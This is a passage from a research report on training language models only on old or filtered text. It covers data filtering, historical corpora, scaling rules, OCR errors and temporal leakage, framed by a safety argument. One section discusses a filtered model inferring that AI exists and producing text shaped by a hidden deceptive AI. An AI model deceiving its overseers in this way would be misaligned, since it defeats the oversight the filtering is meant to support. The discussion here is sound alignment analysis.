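More precise filters may do less damage. Radford, who helped build talkie, worked with Rathi on removing medical knowledge from language models. Their paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), found that filtering individual tokens removed as much of this knowledge as filtering whole documents, with less harm to other abilities. The method worked better as models grew. For the largest models, matching an unfiltered model's medical knowledge would take about 7,000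 times the computation. A similar filter for text about AI could drop two sentences about a chatbot from a long article on schools and keep the rest.

AI is harder to remove than either of these. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. That describes the details of a particular virus, but the existence of AI is evident by the 2020s from job advertisements, school rules, jokes, company reports and song lyrics. A list of forbidden terms would have to include "robot", "chatbot" and "AI", and would still miss a student's remark that "the bot did my homework". Filtering for a fairly narrow part of biology removed more than 8% of the documents, so a thorough filter for AI would probably remove considerably more.

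A model needs many documents to learn virology, but it could learn from a single clear sentence that machines now write text. The resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found concerned detailed knowledge, so it may not extend to a simple fact like the existence of AI. Filtering also appears to work less well on general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, than on facts, which matters if the goal is to improve a model's conduct.

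### A skill can survive without its subject

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot provided a rare example of subject filtering in a very large model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version that kept the material, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

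Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, in these demanding tasks, the model received a program's source code, its compiled form and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Moonshot noticed that this ability kept rising as it trained the model further, and traced the rise to security material mixed into general training text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company cut both and, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), kept the model's general coding skills.

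The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them the score would have risen by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and they prevented only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. Most of the improvement must have come from what was left after the cuts. This makes sense, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing one.

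This test was less clean than the one in biology. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filter came after K3's original pretraining and left in place whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. A model that had never read anything about security might have done much worse, although it would still have had the coding skills. The result is therefore better evidence about filtering late than about filtering from the start.

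The comparison suggests that a filter could remove the names, dates and designs of particular AI systems, which are facts like those in biology. Reasoning about what a thinking machine might do is closer to a skill. It draws on programming, statistics, psychology and stories about people who deceive each other, and nobody would want to remove all of those from a model meant for research.

### What a model could infer from the gap

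Even a perfect filter for explicit mentions would leave indirect evidence. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models could recover a fact that no single training document states. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without examples in the prompt or step-by-step reasoning. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated facts.

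*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites related work in which models could describe behaviours they had been trained to show, without being given a description. It also cites experiments in which models learned more from sources whose claims other training text supported. If that holds for filtered text, a sentence about AI that the filter missed might have more influence than its length suggests, because it would explain much of the other data.

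Even if filtering removed every mention of AI from 2020s text, a model might infer that AI existed from its effects. It could read that a maker of graphics chips had become one of the most valuable companies in the world, that the United States had restricted exports of those chips, that electricity companies were struggling to supply new data centres, and that many teachers had gone back to handwritten exams. Each fact has other possible explanations, but the invention of machines that can write would explain them all. This inference is much harder than identifying Paris from a list of distances, and no experiment has shown a model making it. More capable models would presumably be better at it, and the safety argument matters most for those models.

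A model might also notice the filter. Hubinger and colleagues warn that removing contradictory text works only if the model doesn't simply learn to predict the filtering process. When AI-written text is removed, the model is supposed to learn that the data leaves out AI authors, but when all mentions of AI are removed, it must conclude that AI doesn't exist. If it concludes instead that AI exists and someone has deleted every mention of it, it will write text that never mentions AI but may still come from a world with a deceptive AI in it. Anyone reading the output would find it hard to tell which conclusion the model had reached.

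A historical cutoff leaves far fewer clues about AI than filtering later text does. Newspapers from 1930 have no gaps where mentions of AI were removed, because there was no AI to write about. The remaining clue is the model's own existence, which a filtered model would have too. But the cutoff also excludes every other discovery and event since 1930, whereas filtered text could still cover modern medicine, law and physics.

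Neither approach gives a model that is both ignorant of AI and useful for alignment research. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the biology removed from their training data once the relevant paper's abstract was in the prompt. A user could likewise supply papers on machine learning, and the model might reason about them well. But it would also learn from them that AI exists, so for that request it would lose the ignorance that was supposed to make it safe.

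## How much text survives from before each date, and how usable is it?

Any cutoff up to the mid-1940s keeps nearly all real AI systems out of the training text, so builders can pick the date in that range that leaves the most usable text. Even the best choice leaves little by current standards. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens, about 170 times as many as the 260 billion in talkie's training text.

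### The main collections

The best-documented source of old text is Institutional Books, a set of volumes from Harvard's library that Google began scanning in 2006. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (*Institutional Books 1.0*, 2025) retrieved the machine transcriptions and released the 983,004 volumes they believed to be in the public domain. These contain 242 billion tokens in about 250 languages.

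Several vintage models depend on Institutional Books. Luo and colleagues used it for 52.7 billion of the 54 billion tokens (97.7%) in TypewriterCorpus, the training text of TypewriterLM, which covers 1700 to 1913. Their nine other sources, including books from the British Library, parliamentary debates and records of London criminal trials, added only 1.25 billion tokens in total. The talkie team also used Institutional Books, along with newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Because the collections overlap, adding up their sizes would count many books twice.

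Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report a larger collection of 600 billion tokens of dated text, although they trained each Ranke-4B model on only 80 billion. The highest figure is an estimate from Levine and colleagues, who think they could expand talkie's training text to "well over a trillion tokens". They call the estimate preliminary and don't say how much of the text would be in English.

Other languages have much less text. Kocur collected 3.1 billion words (6.7 billion tokens) of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Most of it came from the Internet Archive, where Kocur worked through the whole list of about 358,000 Polish items from those years. Almost four fifths of the text came from one library in Kraków. More Polish text survives, including the best newspapers of the period, which are held by the National Library. Kocur couldn't download their transcriptions in the summer of 2026,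 but they were open to anyone by November.

All these figures are rough because each project splits text into tokens differently. Cargnelutti and colleagues counted the tokens in Harvard's scanned books with the tokenizers of five modern models and got totals ranging from 248 billion to 311 billion. A difference of 10% or 20% between two collections therefore means very little.

### How the text is spread over time, languages and subjects

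Cargnelutti and colleagues found a usable publication date for 729,604 volumes, about two thirds of Harvard's scanned collection. The table adds together their counts for each decade to show how many of these volumes were published before each cutoff.

| Cutoff | Dated Harvard volumes up to then | Share of all dated volumes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1799 | 14,116 | 2% |
| End of 1849 | 120,820 | 17% |
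| End of 1899 | 484,584 | 66% |
| End of 1929 | 705,260 | 97% |
| End of 1949 | 714,569 | 98% |

Moving the cutoff from 1899 to 1929 increases the number of volumes by almost half, which gives a 1930 model a real advantage over a 1900 model with almost no added exposure to AI. Another twenty years adds only about 1%. The drop presumably reflects which books Harvard and Google chose to scan rather than a fall in publishing, since fewer than 2% of the volumes have a known copyright. Including newspapers and magazines would change these figures somewhat, because the collection consists of books and other bound volumes from a research library.

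The undated third is a problem for anyone who wants a strict cutoff. It includes periodicals, for which the catalogue usually gives the years of the whole series instead of the year of each volume. Builders can leave such material out, or include it and risk letting in later text. Cristi Constantin, a hobbyist who describes building a pre-1900 model in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (2026), dropped every document without a year. That excluded most of Project Gutenberg, which has some of the cleanest old text because volunteers transcribe and proofread it. Constantin could establish the year with certainty for only 5,300 of its tens of thousands of books.

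English makes up 44% of the tokens in Institutional Books, German 17% and French 14%. No other language reaches 5%, though seventeen have more than a billion tokens each. Levine and colleagues trained talkie mainly on English because they are native speakers and needed to check the source documents themselves. Adding Harvard's German and French text to its English text would increase the total by about 70%, from 106 billion tokens to 182 billion. A model might not gain as much from this as from 70% more English, but the added text would cover many more people and events.

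The volumes are also spread unevenly across subjects. Cargnelutti and colleagues used a small language model to sort them by topic, and it put 24% under language and literature, 13% under law, 12% under philosophy, psychology and religion, and 11% under science. It put less than 2% under technology. Evans points out that people in 1800 probably never wrote down much of their practical engineering knowledge, so more scanning wouldn't recover it. Evans suggests that pictures of surviving machines and tools could fill part of the gap.

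### Copyright and the decades before the web

Works published in 1930 entered the public domain in the United States on 1 January 2026, after 95 years of copyright. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as talkie's cutoff for this reason. Another year of works enters the public domain each January. From 2041, a model with a cutoff at the end of 1945 could be trained on everything published in the United States up to that date without copyright concerns.

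Some later work is already out of copyright. A book published in the United States between 1931 and 1963 lost its copyright after 28 years unless the owner renewed it, and many owners didn't. This is probably why the newspapers behind StoriesLM run as late as 1963. Checking renewals one title at a time is slow. Many other countries count the copyright term from the author's death, and Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that some of the Harvard volumes may be in the public domain in the United States but still protected elsewhere.

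Copyright makes text from after the US public-domain cutoff harder to collect and much harder to publish. This matters for a safety proposal because outsiders need to see the training text to check what is in it. Later cutoffs are still possible, and three of the five Ranke-4B cutoffs (1933, 1939 and 1946) fall after the public-domain one.

The decades from 1931 to the spread of the web in the 1990s are the hardest to cover. Most of the text is still in copyright, and most of it exists only on paper. The Harvard collection has fewer than 5,000 dated volumes from each of these decades, compared with 131,338 from 1900 to 1909. Evans argues that much of the highest-quality material survives from 1950 and 1990, including scientific papers, official statistics and encyclopedias. Casual conversation like that on Reddit is missing, but this may not matter much for forecasting or science. Evans seems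 right about what survives, but a paper in a publisher's archive isn't available to a small research team.

Usenet, a network of discussion groups that began before the web, is one possible source of conversation. A user has proposed a collection of Usenet posts from 1980 to 2013 on the talkie project's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The posts would suit a much later cutoff than talkie's and would include plenty of discussion of computers and AI.

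The supply of text is much better from about 2000 onwards. The yearly finance models used only about 100 billion tokens per year, but for the later years the limit seems to be cost rather than the amount of text. FineWeb, the public collection of web pages on which Levine and colleagues trained talkie's modern twin, has about 15 trillion tokens, captured between 2013 and 2024. Keeping only the pages captured before 2020 would still leave trillions. The capture date also reliably limits how recent the text can be, because a page captured in 2015 can't contain anything written in 2016.

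Training a separate model for each year multiplies the cost. Evans suggests that the models share most of their training. A builder would train one model on everything up to 2021, then make two copies and train one on newer text and the other on more passes over the old text. Evans expects the resulting models to be slightly worse than models trained separately.

### From tokens to model size

Builders can turn a number of tokens into a sensible model size with a rule from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, published in 2022 and often called the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained. It begins with a formula for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, which *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives as

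*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the unpredictability that would remain even with a perfect model. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks with more training text. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* floating-point operations (FLOP). For each token, making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model therefore has to be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best results.

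A collection of *D* tokens therefore supports a model with *D*/20 parameters, and training that model takes 0.3 × *D*² FLOP. Halving the text cuts the computation it supports to a quarter. The table applies this rule to one pass over each collection.

| Text | Tokens | Parameters by the rule | FLOP by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocur's Polish text, 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion | 0.34 billion | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
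| TypewriterCorpus, 1700–1913 | 54 billion | 2.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| Ranke-4B training text | 80 billion | 4 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |
| talkie training text, to 1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Ranke-4B full collection | 600 billion | 30 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| A trillion tokens of old text | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Inkling's training text | 45 trillion | 2,250 billion | 6 × 10²⁶ |

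Ranke-4B and talkie are exactly the size that the rule gives for their training text, and Kocur's largest model, with 349 million parameters, is very close. TypewriterLM has 7.2 billion parameters, far too many for its 54 billion tokens of text, but Luo and colleagues repeated the text to train it on about 140 billion tokens, or roughly 19 per parameter.

The trillion-token row uses about as much computation as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for a total of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. By the later rule, GPT-3 was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on, so a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens should do better if the text is equally good. Levine and colleagues go further, saying that their trillion tokens should be enough to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Their claim is harder to assess because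 OpenAI has not published how much computation GPT-3.5 took, and it seems optimistic given the poor quality of much old text.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter shows how to spend a fixed amount of computation, not how large a model a collection can support. AI companies often train on far more text per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run. People building vintage models can run out of text more easily than money. Kocur trained the largest Polish model for about $67 on a single rented graphics card. By comparison, Evans thought in 2024 that a state-of-the-art model might cost more than $200 million.

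### Reading the same text more than once

The simplest way to get more from a small collection is to train on it several times. Each complete pass through the text is called an epoch. Repetition works because a model doesn't learn everything in the text in one epoch, but it learns less from each additional one.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They found that up to about four passes are almost as good as the same amount of fresh text, after which the benefit of each pass falls away. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

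*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R** × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R**))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R** is a constant of about 15. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM for 2.59 passes, so *R* is 1.59, and the formula gives the equivalent of about 2.5 passes over fresh text, only about 3% less than if every token had been fresh. Four passes over talkie's 260 billion tokens would be worth about 970 billion fresh ones. According to the formula, even unlimited repetition is worth no more than about 16 times the original text.

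Later work suggests that the formula overestimates the benefit of many passes, because it assumes that repetition never does harm. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Their predictions of unseen text improved at first and then got worse because the models were overfitting, or memorizing details of the training text that don't help elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this effect but fitted their formula without most of the runs that showed it.

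Large models overfit more easily. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that the harm from repetition depends on a single quantity, the number of extra passes multiplied by the model's parameters per unique token. For a model built by the 20-to-1 rule, each extra pass adds 0.05 to this quantity. TypewriterLM reaches about 0.21 with 1.59 extra passes because it is large relative to its training text. Kocur's largest model reaches about 0.05.

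Kocur's three models had a milder version of the problem. All three were trained on two passes over the same Polish text. After training, the gap between how well a model predicted its training text and unseen text was more than two and a half times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest. The second pass still helped, but adding parameters helped about twice as much.

Builders can also use regularization, a set of methods for reducing memorization, or change the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between updates to its parameters. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that batch size matters when text is scarce. The best results sometimes required so many sequential updates that training would take impractically long with any number of chips. These experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion unique tokens, so it isn't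 certain that the findings apply to a model the size of talkie.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes between training limited by compute, by text and by parameters. Repeating text helps only when text is the limit. A team that lacks the compute for one full pass over 600 billion tokens has no reason to repeat any of them.

Builders get some repetition even if they don't want it. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, divided the Harvard text into 1.39 billion paragraphs and found that about 124 million (9%) were duplicates. Reprints, new editions and long quotations in legal and religious books would all produce these. The team marked the duplicates but didn't delete them, because removing paragraphs leaves holes in books. Their cleaned version has 217 billion tokens instead of 242 billion.

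### Letting an old model write more old text

A language model can also turn existing documents into new training text. Evans notes that AI companies already do this. One model rewrites a real document in different words or a different order, and another trains on the results. The rewriting adds no facts, but it lets the second model learn each fact from several wordings, which should work better than training on the same sentence many times.

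A modern model used to rewrite documents from 1900 could add later knowledge to them. Evans therefore proposes bootstrapping, in which builders train a weak model on clean text from 1900, use it to rewrite that text, and then train a better model on the originals and the rewrites together. No later knowledge could enter at this stage, because no modern model is used.

The first model has to write well enough for its text to be worth training on. A weak model makes factual mistakes and loses track of arguments, and a second model would learn those faults along with the facts. Paraphrasing is easier than writing from nothing, because the model can copy from the original document. The larger vintage models might now be able to do it, but none of the projects described here has reported pretraining a model this way. Luo and colleagues used their 1913 model to write questions for answers taken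 from old books, but only for post-training.

Even if bootstrapping works, it can't replace a wider collection, because rewriting a thousand Boston sermons won't produce a description of a Polish factory. Bootstrapping would help most with books that a model has trained on but learned little from, which happens more often when the transcription is noisy.

### What bad transcription costs

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page of a vintage model's training text has to be transcribed. Nearly all of this is done with OCR, in which a program finds the text in a scanned image and identifies the letters.

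Levine and colleagues trained models on two versions of the same pre-1931 texts, one transcribed by people and the other by conventional OCR. With the same amount of computation, the models trained on OCR text achieved 30% of the performance of those trained on the human transcriptions. Using simple rules to correct or remove typical errors in the OCR text raised this to about 70%.

This is the strongest evidence that transcription is a serious limit, but the percentages are hard to interpret. The chart shows average "learning efficiency" over 63 tests without defining the term. If the percentage applied directly to token counts, talkie's 260 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 180 billion clean ones, but it may not work that way. Transcription errors clearly do make learning less efficient, because a model trained on garbled text uses part of its capacity to learn which errors are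 common, and a rare name may appear correctly spelled only once or twice in its training data.

A sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* shows how bad OCR text can get. "The Emerald City" has become "the Emerald Cit4", and whole phrases nearby have turned into carets and quotation marks. Constantin saw the effect of such errors when training an early test model on files in alphabetical order, which happened to put the clean books first. When the model reached a large set of badly transcribed London texts, its predictions steadily got worse.

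Scrambled text is often a bigger problem than wrong letters. Kocur tried to correct twenty short passages from the Polish text by hand. In the eleven that could be corrected, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong, which is good enough for most purposes. The other nine were beyond repair because the OCR program had read straight across two newspaper columns. Lines from one article alternated with lines from another, or a sentence stopped halfway and a different one began.

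Twenty passages from twelve documents is a small sample, so the true share of ruined text could easily be a quarter or two thirds. Kocur also worked without the original page images. Still, the result shows a weakness in automatic checks. Kocur's program for spotting misread words estimated that only 1.57% of words were damaged, because it checked words one at a time. That method can miss passages that make no sense because their columns are mixed up, since every word in them can be correct.

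Old pages often have complex layouts, and OCR has to work out where each block of text begins and ends and in which order to read the blocks. This is easy for a novel with one column per page but harder for a newspaper, which has many narrow columns, headlines, advertisements and articles that continue elsewhere. Issues of periodicals make up 94% of Kocur's Internet Archive documents. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that tables, maps, graphs and sheet music are also hard to represent as plain text, even when OCR gets every word right. Faded ink, stained paper and unfamiliar typefaces cause further errors by making the text itself harder to recognize.

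Lowry-Duda and colleagues used a small modern model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, to measure how surprising every paragraph in the Harvard collection was. The least surprising came from an American patent report from 1906, where the OCR program had read a column of the index as a paragraph repeating "General Electric Company" over and over. The most surprising paragraphs were mostly garbled OCR. Builders could therefore discard text from both ends of the scale.

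That method needs care with older books, because a filter that removed the most surprising text would tend to remove the oldest and leave a collection that reads more like the present. Median surprisingness fell from about 2.5 bits per byte for volumes from the seventeenth century to 1.4 for the mid-nineteenth and 1.0 for the mid-twentieth. Some of this drop must reflect better printing and transcription, but old spelling and vocabulary are also harder for a modern model to predict.

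Other measures of quality are also uncertain. Two automatic scores for the Harvard text both average about 88 out of 100, but they differ by around 10 points for books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, and Cargnelutti and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. They also trained a classifier to label lines so that they could rejoin broken paragraphs and remove page numbers. It marked 13% of 18.4 billion lines as noise or broken text, but it was right only 71% of the time in tests.

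### Transcribers that insert modern facts

The newest transcription programs are vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as input. They are more accurate than conventional OCR and can handle complicated pages because they have learned what newspapers and tables look like. Luo and colleagues cite recent tests suggesting that such models could eventually transcribe every kind of historical document.

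Transcribing old documents with vision-language models creates a new risk for a vintage model, because modern information can enter its training data. A vision-language model writes its transcription one token at a time, predicting each token from both the image and the patterns it learned from modern text. It relies mainly on the image where the print is clear, but more on those patterns where the page is torn or smudged. Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to "hallucinate modern facts" into the old documents.

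Suppose a newspaper from 1919 has a damaged line about "the Great War". A modern transcriber might fill the gap with "World War I". The sentence would be readable and almost correct, but nobody in 1919 had reason to number the war, and a model trained on it could learn that a second one followed. Conventional OCR would more likely have produced "the Gr^at Wa7", which is useless but reveals nothing about later events. Better transcription can therefore make a collection worse for training a model with a historical cutoff, and the errors are harder to find because they look like ordinary prose.

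The same problem matters for keeping AI out of the training text. A transcription program trained on text about computers could turn a smudged word in an 1890s engineering journal into a modern technical term. One such error would do little harm, but a program that transcribes hundreds of millions of pages could make many. Levine and colleagues don't say how often they saw modern facts appear, so it is hard to tell whether the extra accuracy is worth the risk. Builders could reduce the risk by comparing the new transcription with the conventional one and rejecting new words that look nothing like the old ones, although this would also discard some of the best corrections.

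Levine and colleagues are instead developing what they call a vintage OCR system, and plan to use it to retranscribe all of talkie's training text. They haven't described how it works. If it learned language only from old text, its guesses at words it couldn't read might be wrong, but they wouldn't add information from after the cutoff.

Retranscription also requires the page images. Harvard's scanned collection has about 394 million pages. Cargnelutti and colleagues withheld the images from their first release but offered to share them with researchers. Lowry-Duda and colleagues used only the existing OCR text, partly because many libraries have inherited transcriptions that they can't afford to redo.

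Another approach is to start from text that people have already checked. The Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM* project, which runs at Oxford from September 2026 to August 2027, is building a training corpus from digitized texts that scholars have edited and verified over generations. Such text avoids most transcription errors, but there isn't much of it, and editors sometimes change what they transcribe. Kocur's cleanest source, a library of Polish literature transcribed with modernized spelling, supplied 48 million of the 6.7 billion tokens, or about 0.7%.

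## How does later knowledge get into old text?

Edited texts often contain writing from long after the original work. A 1950 edition of an 1850 novel may have a new introduction, added footnotes and modernized spelling, and a library may still catalogue it under 1850. When information from after the cutoff date reaches a model, researchers call it temporal leakage. This leakage can undermine both forecasting tests and the safety argument.

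### Later editions and wrong dates

The Polish collection provides some of the best-documented cases. A small part of it came from Wolne Lektury, an online library of transcribed literature that files each text under the literary period of the original work, even if the text is a translation made decades later. After training the models, Kocur checked the library's records for 2,714 documents and found 90 that were certainly later than 1918. Eleven were volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s, and the rest were translations still in copyright.

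These 90 documents make up 0.04% of the whole collection. Adding every work whose author or translator lived past 1918 gives an upper limit of 0.38% for this source. Most of this text probably reveals later vocabulary rather than later events, since a translator of Proust, for example, had little reason to mention the politics of the 1930s. Similarly, the library modernizes spelling, printing "komisja" (commission) where many newspapers of the time had "komisya". This could mislead a linguist, but a model can't learn about the events of the 1930s from it.

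Catalogue dates can also be wrong. Kocur checked 3,978 documents that had reached the Internet Archive from outside the Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from the Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. A filter that relied on dates alone would have let all thirteen through.

Journals and other series cause a more systematic error, because Harvard's catalogue may date a volume by the year its series began. Luo and colleagues kept everything dated 1913 or earlier, so they may have included volumes printed long afterwards.

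Luo and colleagues discovered this by asking TypewriterLM about later events. Asked in which year the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, the model answered that it was proclaimed on November 27, 1918. That is almost five years after the cutoff, so the year must have come from later text. They found a likely source in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The volume dates the declaration to October 18, so the model either got the day wrong or learned it elsewhere.

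An earlier version of the model also gave 1964 as the date of the Civil Rights Act. The likely source was a passage crediting the civil rights movement for the Act, in a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The revised model did not exactly reproduce this answer. A third answer correctly dated the International Labour Organization to 1919, but Luo and colleagues have not traced its source.

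Both traced volumes are US government publications, probably because works of the federal government have no copyright in the United States. A copyright check would exclude most American books from 1964 but let through the House's journal from any year. One wrong date for a long-running series can also admit dozens of volumes at once. Builders could fix this by finding the year of each volume, though for many they would have to read it off the title page.

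### What libraries and scanners add

A correctly dated book can pick up later text before it reaches a training set. Luo and colleagues found ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", library mottoes, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. Digitization then adds web addresses and fragments of web-page code. A transcription program may also insert modern facts, as described above.

The best-known example is the line "Digitized by Google", which Google adds to the pages it scans. It appears in the London texts from 1800 to 1875 used to train TimeCapsuleLLM. Wilkowski (2026) points out in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* that the line then turned up in the model's answers.

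A stray stamp or web address does little harm to a small model, which learns only that the words tend to appear near Victorian prose. It could matter more for the capable predictors in the safety argument. Such a model might infer that someone with much later technology had processed its training text, which is a clue to what kind of thing the model is. Stamps and web addresses are therefore worth removing, even though they contain almost no information about later events.

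### What talkie knows about the years after 1930

talkie is the most striking case, because its builders made a serious effort to keep later text out. Levine and colleagues asked it who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he signed. It named Franklin D. Roosevelt, gave his term as 1933 to 1937, and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act.

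Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so a model trained on no later text might have guessed his name, but it could hardly have guessed the titles of three laws. The answer also contains mistakes. It dates the last two laws to 1935, although Congress passed all three in 1933, and Roosevelt remained president until 1945. This mixture of correct names and wrong dates suggests that the model was trained on a limited amount of later text, not a full account of the period.

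It isn't entirely clear which model gave this answer. The announcement's text attributes the knowledge of Roosevelt and the New Deal, his programme of economic reforms, to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie, but the caption beside the answer attributes it to the released 13-billion-parameter version. Both versions probably have the knowledge, since the announcement describes the larger model as "additionally aware" of some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues tested the larger model's conversational version themselves. In one run it correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, but credited it to a law Congress never passed, one creating a "national economic council".

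Levine and colleagues attribute talkie's knowledge of the 1930s and 1940s to imperfect filtering of its pretraining text. Some of that knowledge could instead have come from post-training, in which a modern model judged talkie's replies and chatted with it. But post-training seems unlikely to be the main source of so many facts about those decades, since there was no particular reason for its prompts to cover them.

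The larger version of talkie has wider knowledge than the smaller one, which may mean that leakage gets worse with scale. The comparison is only suggestive, because Levine and colleagues don't say whether both versions were trained on the same text. But bigger models generally retain more from passages that appear only a few times in their training text, so a leak that has little effect on a small model could become usable knowledge in a large one. Luo and colleagues also expect leakage to get worse with scale.

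The dates of the leaked events matter if the goal is to keep AI out of the training text. Text that describes the division of Germany must come from 1945 or later, around the time the public first heard of electronic computers. Levine and colleagues don't report that talkie knows anything about computers, but once text from those years has got in, the cutoff date alone can't guarantee that text about computers stayed out.

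### Web pages that change after their date

A model with a 2019 cutoff can be trained on web pages instead of scanned books, but website owners can edit their pages at any time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a page can change while its stated publication date stays the same, and that its sidebars, comments and advertisements may contain newer information. Financial records can also change. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures.

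El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered search results contain later information. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. A language model then checked 38,879 of the results and found later information in 33.2% of them. The share was 46.3% for questions opened in 2021 and 26.6% for those opened in 2025, presumably because older pages have had more time to change.

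Three of their examples show how it happens:

- A database of missile tests first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023.
- An article from 2016 was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for a training set. The searches looked for pages about unresolved questions, the kind of page that people keep updating. The language model's judgements also matched the scores of human reviewers on only 76% of a sample. But a training filter that relied on the date printed on the page would let these examples through, just as the search engine did.

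The crawl date, when an automated program copied the page, is a better choice than the publication date because the copy can't include later edits. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) used crawl dates in *DatedGPT* to build twelve yearly models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) describes the dates in its FineWeb text as publication timestamps. FineWeb records crawl dates, so the error seems to be in the description, not the models. Filtering by publication date would have let in pages published before the cutoff but edited after it.

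A crawl date gives only the latest possible date for a text, which may be much older. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and found which month's versions each language model predicted best. The RedPajama model had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but it best predicted versions from around mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023, because web crawls had picked up old copies from across the web.

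Standard methods for removing duplicates had missed many of these copies, including some that differed only in spacing. Another training set excluded Wikipedia's site but still contained its articles, copied from other sites. In the ordinary models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the old copies led to outdated answers. Old copies don't leak later knowledge into a vintage model, but they may cause a model with a 2019 cutoff to mostly describe the world of several years earlier. The copied Wikipedia articles also show that blocking a website doesn't keep its text out of a training set. The same problem affects attempts to remove writing about AI.

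Removing duplicates can also distort a historical dataset. *RedPajama* (2024) worked backwards from the newest crawl when removing duplicates from a later web collection. If a page stayed the same from 2016 to 2022, this method keeps only the 2022 copy. Selecting only the crawls from before 2020 then loses the page altogether and leaves too many pages that later changed or disappeared. Applying the cutoff before removing duplicates avoids this problem.

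Wikipedia offers a cleaner solution because it stores every dated revision of its articles. For Time Machine GPT, Drinkall and colleagues rebuilt the encyclopedia as it stood on 31 December of each year, including each page's title at the time. They added dated news articles, so all of each model's training text had a known date. Few other websites keep such a history, so Drinkall and colleagues expected larger models to need general web crawls. Yan and colleagues have since used such crawls, as have Kelly and colleagues, who trained on a trillion tokens in total.

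### How the filters work and what gets through

Dataset builders usually start by discarding every document with a catalogue date after the cutoff and, if they are strict, every document without a date. This removes most later text with little effort, but it misses modern editions and late journal volumes that are catalogued under older dates.

The next step is to delete unwanted lines with rules. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, donor notes and web addresses this way. They also removed title-page lines with publishers' addresses and prices, and the credits of editors and shorthand writers in the records of London trials. Such rules work only when the transcription is accurate enough for them to match the text. Conventional OCR often turns the Google logo into something like "VjOOQIC", which a search for "Google" won't find.

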